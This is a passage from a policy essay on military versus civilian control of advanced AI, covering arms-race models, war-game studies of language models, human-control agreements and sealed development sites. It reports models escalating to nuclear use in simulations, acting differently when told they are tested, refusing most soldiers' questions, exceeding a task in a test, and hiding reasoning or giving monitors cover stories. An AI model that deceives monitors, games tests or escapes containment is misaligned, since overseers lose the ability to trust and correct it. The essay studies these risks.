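Tan's result depends heavily on his assumption that the race is already under way, as the last column of the table shows. His nuclear formula compares striking with a peace in which nobody strikes, while his AGI formula compares deploying with a future in which the rival deploys. If a state believed that its rival would also wait, the two formulas would be identical and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. In an earlier RAND model of the choice before the race begins, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Given the doubts about whether China is racing, Tan's assumption is a large one, though founding a military project could help to make it true.

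He also assumes that the loser can't strike back because AGI would let the winner dominate it in every field. If a rival could instead use sabotage, sanctions or a limited attack to impose an expected loss of 100 only on whichever state deployed first, the prize needed to justify deploying first would rise from 2 to 202. The loss has to fall mainly on the first mover, however. A nuclear war that ruined both countries equally, whichever had deployed first, would cancel out as the AI catastrophe does.

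The loser could probably retaliate, at least at first. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Patell and Guest also argue that a decisive advantage would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would first have to apply it. A very capable model might design a missile defense in a week, for example, but its owner would still have to build thousands of interceptors.

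Old weapons may not stay effective, though. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated research, an attacker might find weaknesses faster than a navy could correct them. Tan's assumption is therefore implausible when a country first gets AGI but could become true some years later. The loser would be most tempted to launch a preventive attack during those years, when it could still retaliate but knew it was losing that ability.

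An army would probably try to shorten this period, because the main military reason to own new models is to turn them into usable weapons quickly. It would also be less willing than a company to share the benefits. Tan shows that sharing the prize with the loser makes both sides more patient, and a company that sells its models abroad shares a little of it. But even if the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the threshold in the example rises only from 2 to 4, and the states would have to share almost equally to remove the suicide region.

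### The case for a secure lead

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the dangers of a race. He argues that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for safety, for example by devoting months to alignment while its rivals were far behind. Tan's model partly supports him. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, the leader could wait without fear of losing. It could then weigh the full risk of catastrophe, and its threshold for deploying would rise from 2 to 102. A well-funded military project that prevented theft might be the surest way to build and keep such a lead.

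The argument works only if the rival accepts being far behind. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive attack, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. Tan sees a related danger near the end of the race, when a state that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Good information therefore makes the final months more dangerous, even though it calms the early years.

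The leader must also know how far ahead it is. That would be difficult if both sides ran secret military projects, because each would hide the evidence the other needed to relax.

A lead also does not by itself make a government want to slow down. Mazarr writes that American officials already believe they are ahead and can stay there, yet in September the Pentagon refused to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A larger lead might change these attitudes, but so far officials have sought to extend the lead they believe they have.

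A leading state that wanted to slow down could try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States make public promises that would have serious consequences for it if broken, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern its models' behavior, and set internal rules for how the models are used. Their main concerns are that consequences that deter a government today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power, and that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Military command makes the second problem worse, because the next president could replace the officers in charge and give their successors different orders.

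But a rival doesn't need complete confidence in such promises. Patell and Guest think modest reassurance might be enough to keep a rival from attacking if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one. The reassurance would only need to last until the rival caught up or found another source of security. The president can offer this reassurance wherever the models are built, though outsiders could check it more easily at a lab they were allowed to visit.

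## Escalation through use and misuse of the models

A country can also start or widen a war by how it uses a powerful model. A commander may deliberately use a working model for something reckless or illegal, leaders may follow a model's bad advice, or an automated system may do something nobody ordered. Armed forces already run these risks with models they buy from companies, so the question here is whether the risks would grow if the military built the models too.

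Each danger needs a different safeguard. Only someone with the authority to refuse can stop a reckless commander. Armed forces can catch some bad advice by testing models before use and comparing several answers. They can prevent some accidents by limiting what a system may do without a human check.

### Offensive cyber operations

The clearest current example of powerful military use is breaking into other countries' computer networks, as the NSA's work with Mythos shows. American officials accuse China of similar conduct. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

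Spying on networks is ordinary work for an intelligence agency and not misuse in itself. The danger of escalation comes from scale and secrecy. Break-ins used to need scarce specialists, so an agency had to choose its targets carefully. If a model does most of the hacking, a commander can approve a campaign against thousands of systems without knowing what each one does, and one of them may belong to a hospital or an early-warning network. The public and most legislators may learn of the campaign only when the other side retaliates.

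Military control of development would affect who decides what to do with the software flaws a model finds. Whoever finds a flaw in widely used software can either keep it for an attack or tell the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies as well as to the government, so no single organization made that choice for every flaw. If an army trained the only such model, the same organization would find the flaws, decide which to disclose and carry out the attacks. The United States has a procedure in which civilian departments help decide whether to disclose a flaw, and Congress could require a military lab to follow it. But the procedure works only for flaws that the lab reports.

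### Simulated nuclear crises

Most of the evidence on bad advice from models comes from war games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led simulated countries. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are long obsolete, and the studies are now mainly of historical interest.

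*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a longer experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely modeled on the Cold War, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

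The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while a strategic attack strikes the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
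| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models threatened all-out war much more often than they started it, but the gap between threat and use was not wide for tactical nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out war occurred only three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser action, and a rule that simulated accidents and broken communications replaced it with all-out war. Threats also usually failed to make opponents yield, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

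Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game may explain some of this. Every game had a winner, so a model that gave ground moved closer to defeat and gained nothing by avoiding a war. A real government that gives up a disputed island to prevent a nuclear exchange may have chosen well. The result is weak evidence that models would advise governments never to compromise. Military staffs often ask how to win, however, and the result is better evidence that a model playing to win won't point out that a small loss might be preferable.

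Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It won none of its four games against the other models when there was no deadline, but six of eight when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. An army that had tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it too timid.

### Advice without a game to win

In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a very different test in which the models had no opponent and no score. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model played an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Each of eight American and Chinese models answered 9,514 versions of the scenarios five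 times, producing about 380,000 answers.

Here every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests such threats so often could make them seem normal.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a problem for honest users, and it also lets an officer who wants to threaten nuclear force keep asking until the model suggests it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 15% of the time on a given question, the chance that it does so at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%. The officer can then show only that answer to his superiors.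 An automatic record of every question and answer would help expose this.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than added pressure in the prompt did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and a strategic strike was possible raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the models recommend nuclear threats more often than a human staff would.

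### How much the wording matters

Another study from August, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), varied the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt presented this as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. It didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model played 30 times in every combination of four languages and three situations (losing, level and winning).

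When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Across these two situations, the three Claude models together launched in 52 of 180 runs in English and 5 of 180 in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was winning (13% against 53%), but in French and Portuguese it launched every time. The other five models usually launched in more than 80% of runs, whatever the language.

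The language in which a model reasons seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, launches fell from 93% to 37%. He suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. The effect of explicitly telling the model to reason in English should worry a military more. That instruction looks harmless, but the 93% comes from a prompt that included it, and without it the figure was 40%.

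Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, and collected 12,800 ratings. Adding a sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models once it was added. An army that tells a model when its safety is being tested might therefore approve one that behaves quite differently in actual use.

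### One model in four tests

Three of these studies included GPT-5.2, as did a fourth on refusals. In the fourth, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models and found that many of the models refused most of the questions. The researchers work for a company that sells AI to the military.

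| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Soldiers' questions, chosen as likely to meet refusals (FitzGerald and colleagues) | Refused 95% of them |
| Advice to real states in written crises (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |
| Simulated crises against another player (Payne) | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of games |
| A contest in which launching always wins (Touchent) | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

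The percentages measure different things, since a game contains many decisions and an answer only one, but the same model can still look useless to a soldier, cautious when advising and reckless when playing a game. Critics are right that games reward escalation and that prompts shape the results, so no single figure shows how prone a model is to escalate. But prompts would also shape the results in a real crisis, and the person writing them may well be an officer with a deadline and orders to find a way to win.

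The exact figures are out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models that Payne, Jensen and Touchent tested, and the GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 models in Chupilkin's study. None of the studies covers the current leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The models' sensitivity to wording is more likely to persist, because researchers have found it in several generations of models from many developers.

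### Real crises and human mistakes

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examines how models reasoned about the early stages of a real war, this year's conflict in the Middle East, using only the information available at each moment. Their strategic reasoning was often strong, especially on economic and logistical matters, but less reliable on politically ambiguous questions with many actors. At first they predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly. Models can therefore give advice that is too optimistic as well as too aggressive, and a leader who expects a short war may be more willing to start one.

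Humans make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending toward them. A good model might have prevented the attack. But human leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Payne warns against drawing strong conclusions from this record, because it is short and contains only crises that happened to end without a nuclear strike.

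### Accidents in automated action

An automated system can cause an incident even if its commander is responsible and well advised. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a patrol system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. It also warns that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, even if its training data covered many climates. Operators who have learned to trust the system may not notice the failure in time. These arguments are based mostly on known weaknesses of AI rather than on counts of military accidents, but Mythos 5 did exceed its task in a British test, when it went beyond its simulated network.

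Accidents that are unlikely on any one move become likely over a long crisis. At least one occurred in 86% of Payne's games, although his rule gave each move only a small chance of going wrong. In a game of average length, with about 31 moves across both sides, a 6% chance per move would be enough to produce this (1 − 0.94^31). The opponent saw an attack, and only the player whose move had gone wrong knew that it was an accident.

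Governments can reduce this danger by giving each other a quick way to explain what happened. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a summit in Washington in September, the two countries said in written statements that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. China's statement added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. But if the system at fault were a secret military model, its owner would have to reveal something about it to make the explanation believable.

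### Would it matter who trained the model?

The crisis experiments all used publicly available models, and none compared a model trained by an army with one trained by a company. They therefore can't show directly that military control would lead to more escalation. That argument depends on what an army would do differently, and some parts of it have much better evidence than others.

An army would probably train its models to comply more readily. The Pentagon has sought tools that rarely refuse, and FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse. They have a point, since a soldier may need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. But nobody has shown that a model that refuses less recommends more force. Payne suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 restrained in games without a deadline, though he says he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. The four tests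 suggest that refusal and restraint are separate, because GPT-5.2 refused almost all the soldiers' questions but still launched in almost all of Touchent's games. A more direct test would be to give a model the same crisis scenarios before and after military tuning.

Military control would also remove the supplier's veto over how its models are used. The Pentagon's wish to end such vetoes is well documented, but there is no public case in which a supplier's refusal prevented an escalation. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare might have prevented some accidents, but neither of its two limits would have stopped a general from following bad advice about a blockade. A veto could also make a crisis worse if a company withdrew a model that commanders relied on. It is therefore conjecture that losing the veto would lead to more escalation, though this is more plausible for automated weapons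 than for advice.

Military control might shorten the path from training a model to using it in a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is already unusually small, though they don't measure it. The Pentagon now has to negotiate with a company, wait for delivery and test each new version of Claude before using it. An army that trained its own models could skip the negotiation and the wait. It might also rush the testing, since officers would be judging their own service's product, but this too is conjecture.

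The evidence that an army would feel pressure to use its advantage before it faded is weaker than it looks. In Payne's games between rising and declining powers, the models' responses always favored acting before the balance shifted. But at least some of the scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the responses partly repeated the instructions. The research on preventive attack is a better reason to worry about human governments, though it doesn't show that officers who train a model are more eager to use it than officers who buy one.

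A defender of military control can answer that an army may test and restrain its models better than a vendor can. It knows its own weapons, plans and likely enemies, can use classified scenarios that a vendor may never see, and does not want a weapon that starts a war by accident. This is a serious argument, but it mostly supports military testing, and the Pentagon already tests models that companies train. Controlling the training would also let it correct faults without asking the company, which would be useful if the testers could delay deployment. But there is no public evidence that a military restrains its models better than vendors do. Military control would also make this claim much harder for outside researchers to check, because experiments like Payne's need models that the public can use.

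### Rules on human control

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive therefore permits some of what Anthropic's contract prohibited, under certain conditions. It excludes cyber capabilities, and because it covers weapons, it doesn't apply to a model that only gives advice.

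The rules for nuclear weapons are firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use them, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A month earlier, a US national security memorandum had prohibited the use of AI to bypass existing launch procedures. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The models in their study recommended nuclear options most often for North Korea.

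Trump and Xi discussed a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". But AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a narrower commitment. That wording would allow an automated system to carry out minor operations alone, such as returning fire at a border, and these can start a larger war.

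*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. At the same meeting, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two governments announced the incident channel in written statements in September, but the account of the promise about military decisions comes from Bessent's remarks to CNBC.

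Even a written promise to keep humans involved would do little to protect against bad advice, because a general who approves a model's recommendation without questioning it is still involved. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat each question, shuffle the order of the options and report how often the answers agree. A military staff could do the same before showing a commander the model's recommendation, whether the military or a company had trained the model.

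## Sequestered development facilities

An army could take over an AI company and leave its offices, networks and customers exactly as they were. Command and location are separate matters, and some proposals are mainly about location. Their supporters want the most dangerous AI work to happen only in a closed site, much as governments confine research on deadly viruses to special laboratories. Such a sequestered facility has three properties:

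- isolation: walls and guards keep outsiders away, and nothing connects the computers inside to the internet;
- a closed list: only approved people, equipment, data and software may enter;
- exit rules: models, results and knowledge may leave only by a set procedure.

A site needs all three properties. A company that keeps its best model private but lets it browse the web has an exit rule but no isolation. A guarded army data center is isolated, but it has only a weak exit rule if it copies each new model straight to units in the field. None of the properties determines who is in charge, so a general, a civil servant, a company executive or an international director could run the same building by the same rules.

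### The Island and MAGIC

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, described "The Island" in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, reprinted by Today in the Markets as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He imagined that people could legally try to build superintelligence only in an air-gapped enclosure, with no connection to outside networks. Companies could sell the resulting systems "off-island" only if they were provably safe. Narrower AI would face lighter rules, like those for new drugs.

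The Island was a thought experiment, and Hogarth left most of its details unspecified. He named CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for taking risky research away from profit-seeking companies and giving it to an intergovernmental body. CERN is a good precedent for shared ownership, but its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available, so it is a poor model for a secret facility.

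Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

MAGIC would be exclusive because its member states would ban all training elsewhere above a compute limit and require cloud providers to enforce it. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations, the size of the largest training run of 2022 by Hogarth's figures. Today, that limit would outlaw training any frontier model outside MAGIC. Members would also lower the limit as algorithms improved, so the ban would gradually cover more ordinary work.

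The facility's mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible, even if that was slow. Researchers would begin with systems about as capable as the models of 2023 and try to make versions whose workings they understood and whose limits they could prove. They would build stronger systems only after they had succeeded. If the proofs failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas.

For security, MAGIC would use special hardware cut off from the internet and compartmentalize its scientists' work. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, could go to prison for leaks, and could not join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China.

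Any country could join and share the benefits, but few would have researchers inside because, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns, participants in a joint safety project could copy a model's weights, clone the model from its outputs or learn how to rebuild it. People who design tests can often work without full access by sending queries, and those who study a model's internals may be able to use older models.

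Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would accept the plan. They concede that a single center might be slower and less inventive than many, and offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. *Taking control* (2023) also calls for MAGIC, and adds the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. A laboratory could not do this alone, and against a determined state it would need its members' intelligence services and perhaps their armed forces. Even a civilian MAGIC might therefore depend on military power.

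### Proposals since 2023

Later proposals usually take up only part of this plan. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) model a shared AI laboratory on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. Hastings-Woodhouse puts an air-gapped site inside a project run by one government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. A halt would leave no privileged site to capture, but it would also prevent anyone from benefiting from further progress.

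Security engineers have begun working out what a sealed site would require, whoever ran it. In May, Thiergart and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of rules for protecting models from the best intelligence services. They concentrate on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, and argue that work must start now if labs are to have the option by 2028 or 2029. Some of the rules imitate protections that governments have, and they note where the government may have to help. A company could therefore build much of such a site, but perhaps not all.

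The site does not have to be remote. According to the draft's *Security Architecture Overview*, the isolated network can link several buildings over encrypted lines, including an office in San Francisco, if all of them meet the same rules. This would help with recruitment. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. However, using several buildings would mean more entrances to guard.

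### A sealed site for running models

The most developed engineering is for sites that run finished models, which is called inference, but do not train them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) recommends purpose-built inference centers that meet the highest security level. The design combines three techniques that RAND considers mature enough to use today.

Partitioning divides the site into zones so that someone who breaks into one does not gain access to the others. An inner zone might hold the weights and the chips that run them, a second zone the computers that check questions and answers, and a third the staff's terminals.

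Data diodes connect the zones. These links carry information in only one direction, typically because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. A hacker can't reverse a diode by changing the software, because it lacks the hardware to send anything back. A site that answers questions needs one path in and another out. The path out is the weak point, because a compromised computer could hide pieces of the weights among the answers.

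A speed limit on that path would slow theft of the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a link that carries a billion bits a second could leak them all in a little over two hours. At 10,000 bits a second, the same theft would take about 25 years. The slower link still carries roughly 200 words a second, which is enough for a room of analysts but far too little for a product with millions of users. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

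Engineers using formal methods write down exactly what a component must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Such proofs get very hard for large programs, so RAND wants parts with as few features as possible, and proofs for the protocols that pass data between zones. A proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, so it would not prevent other kinds of breach, such as one involving a bribed guard.

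These centers would be inconvenient to use because they would have little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so armed forces are likely early customers. A military that ran one would still depend on the developer for new models and would have to open the site for each new version.

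### Why training is harder to seal

An inference site can stay the same for months, but at a training site the weights change constantly and researchers rewrite the code every day to improve it. Nobody can freeze the software and prove it correct under those conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training.

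Far more also has to be brought into the site, including a huge number of chips and more text than people could inspect for planted examples. Models trained to act as agents also practice on websites and software tools. A sealed site would have to imitate these, and a model trained on imitations might perform worse on the real ones.

Staff are the hardest part of a sequestered facility to isolate, because they go home knowing how the next model works. RAND identifies 44 ways attackers could target this knowledge.

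Sealing off training would still help protect other organizations from models under development, which sealing off only the finished model would not do. For example, the unreleased OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face could not have reached the company from an air-gapped network.

### One model's passage through a site

In the government project Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the technical team gives the project's board a safety case before pre-training a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Civilians lead the board, and a supermajority must approve the training run. The two nuclear bodies she bases the board on have up to five members. If the board had five members and required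 a two-thirds vote, two members could block the run.

If an engineer sees signs during training that the model is trying to break out of its training environment, they alert a designated colleague, who halts the run at once. That colleague never interacts with the model, so the model can't persuade them to let the run continue. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later. If nobody below the board can resolve the matter, the board decides whether to resume training. The president may also order a halt, perhaps because of a diplomatic crisis, but the order must go through the same colleague because no remote switch can reach an air-gapped site.

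The board votes again after pre-training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to further systems or data. It can approve one use and refuse others. For example, if it allows drug research and the model proposes a promising molecule, reviewers check the molecule and send its formula out, while the weights stay inside.

The least settled question is who has the final say over that last step. The MAGIC proposal calls for all of MAGIC's research to be vetted before other researchers see it, even those from member states, but does not say who would do the vetting. Hastings-Woodhouse limits her board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves decisions about strategic uses to other officials. The five powers would be divided roughly as follows.

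| Power | Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | MAGIC | Sealed site under full army command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government, or companies under contract | Presumably the member states | The government, or companies under contract |
| Command over training | Project leaders, if the board agrees | MAGIC, within its safety mandate | The armed service |
| Custody | The project | MAGIC, on the host state's soil | The armed service |
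| Release | Not settled | MAGIC, after vetting | The armed service |
| Use | The board for research, other officials for strategy | MAGIC, then member states for systems it judges safe | The armed service |

In the last column, one chain of command proposes the training run, judges whether it is safe and decides what leaves the facility. The walls and diodes could be the same in all three columns. An engineer's right to stop a run has a military precedent, since the US Navy lets even junior sailors on a carrier's deck suspend flight operations when they see danger. The board's veto would be harder to fit into a military structure.

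### Four hard cases

Suppose the director of a sequestered facility has results that could speed up vaccine research but refuses to share them, saying they are too dangerous. Outsiders can't see the evidence, so they can't tell whether the director is being cautious or trying to keep power. One remedy is to release results automatically after a deadline unless reviewers who do not work for the director object. The facility also depends on outside electricity, money and new chips, which gives its sponsors some leverage. If the facility were under military control, a defense secretary could dismiss a stubborn general faster than dozens of member states could agree to replace the director of an international one. But if the secretary also wanted the results withheld, military discipline would make the refusal more effective.

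A host state could seize the site. Singapore's police would be close to MAGIC, and a treaty would not stop them from entering. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers outside the West will be especially vulnerable to attack. Members could encrypt the stored weights and split the key so that, for example, at least three of five governments had to cooperate to unlock them. A host that seized the site would then get the chips and buildings but no usable model, unless it struck while the model was running or forced the staff to help. Spreading the work over several countries would protect against losing the only copy, but it would also give more hosts something to seize. A national military site avoids the problem because the host already owns it, but it gives one state control of the model, which is what other countries would fear from a seizure.

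A rival country would find a sealed site as hard to judge from outside as a secret army project, even if civilians ran it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose including the rival in the project. Another option is to let the rival monitor the site's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design in which passive splitters on the optical fibers copy the traffic, and a separate facility checks it for compliance while protecting its privacy. A gateway device removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data. The aim is to stop the site from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, without requiring any processor that both sides trust. Whoever runs the site would have to let a foreign power attach equipment to its network. A civilian agency might agree to that, but it is hard to imagine a general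 allowing it on an army's most secret network.

Monitoring the cables would not address all of a rival's concerns. The site's owner could still use a declared model to plan a war and take the plan off the site on paper.

The last case is a model that many people want. Hogarth's test for release was provable safety, and nobody can prove that a large general-purpose model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible. Applied strictly, these standards would keep the model inside the facility for years, while patients and companies went without it and pressure to break the rules grew. The site could release a narrower model or let outsiders send questions through a monitored channel, but both would give away some of the model's abilities. An army would also have a conflict of interest, since a model that helps biologists design medicines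 might also help its weapons programs. The army could cite danger to the public as a reason to keep the model for itself.

### Keeping models inside private labs

Private labs are now debating a weaker version of the same idea. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. One suggestion is to sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the model itself.

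Labs already publish results from models they withhold. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics suits this arrangement because others can check a proof without trusting the model that produced it. Releasing a computer program is riskier, since a disloyal model could hide a flaw that reviewers miss. Rules for what may leave a sequestered facility should therefore depend partly on how well outsiders can check each kind of result.

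An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company says its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. This is reasonable, because internal models may have wider permissions than public ones. Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story, and that some have been hard or impossible to contain in tests. OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

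Withholding a model from customers only limits what leaves the lab. Sequestration would also require the lab to cut the model off from the internet and admit only a short list of people and inputs, which would slow the research the model is meant to speed up. IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Anthropic did delay pre-training of a recent model to improve security, so companies will sometimes accept such delays, but nothing requires them to.

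Even full isolation would leave some of the danger Anthropic describes. A model on a sealed network could still mislead the staff who rely on it, and the people in charge could still use it for something terrible. Models kept for "internal" use may also reach the military. The NSA got access to Mythos when the public did not, so a lab that stopped releasing its best models could still have the armed forces among its few outside users.

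## Civilian, allied and supervised private development

Even at a sealed site, someone has to order the training runs and hold the model weights. Instead of the military, this could be a civilian department, a group of allied governments, or private companies under a regulator. Governments could also agree that nobody may build the next generation of models.

### A civilian national project

In a civilian national project, a department outside the defense ministry would control training, custody and release, and the armed forces would decide only how to use the models they received. The department might own the laboratory or pay a company to run it. Chessen and Martell's comparison with the Apollo program is the best-known argument for something like this, and Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board could be part of such a project.

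The Department of Energy would be the obvious American host, since it has guarded laboratories, cleared scientists and large supercomputers. But Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that those supercomputers have often served nuclear research, so the civilian body with the most relevant experience already works largely for a military customer. Congress could create a new department instead. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a September bill that would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, though it would police the industry rather than build models.

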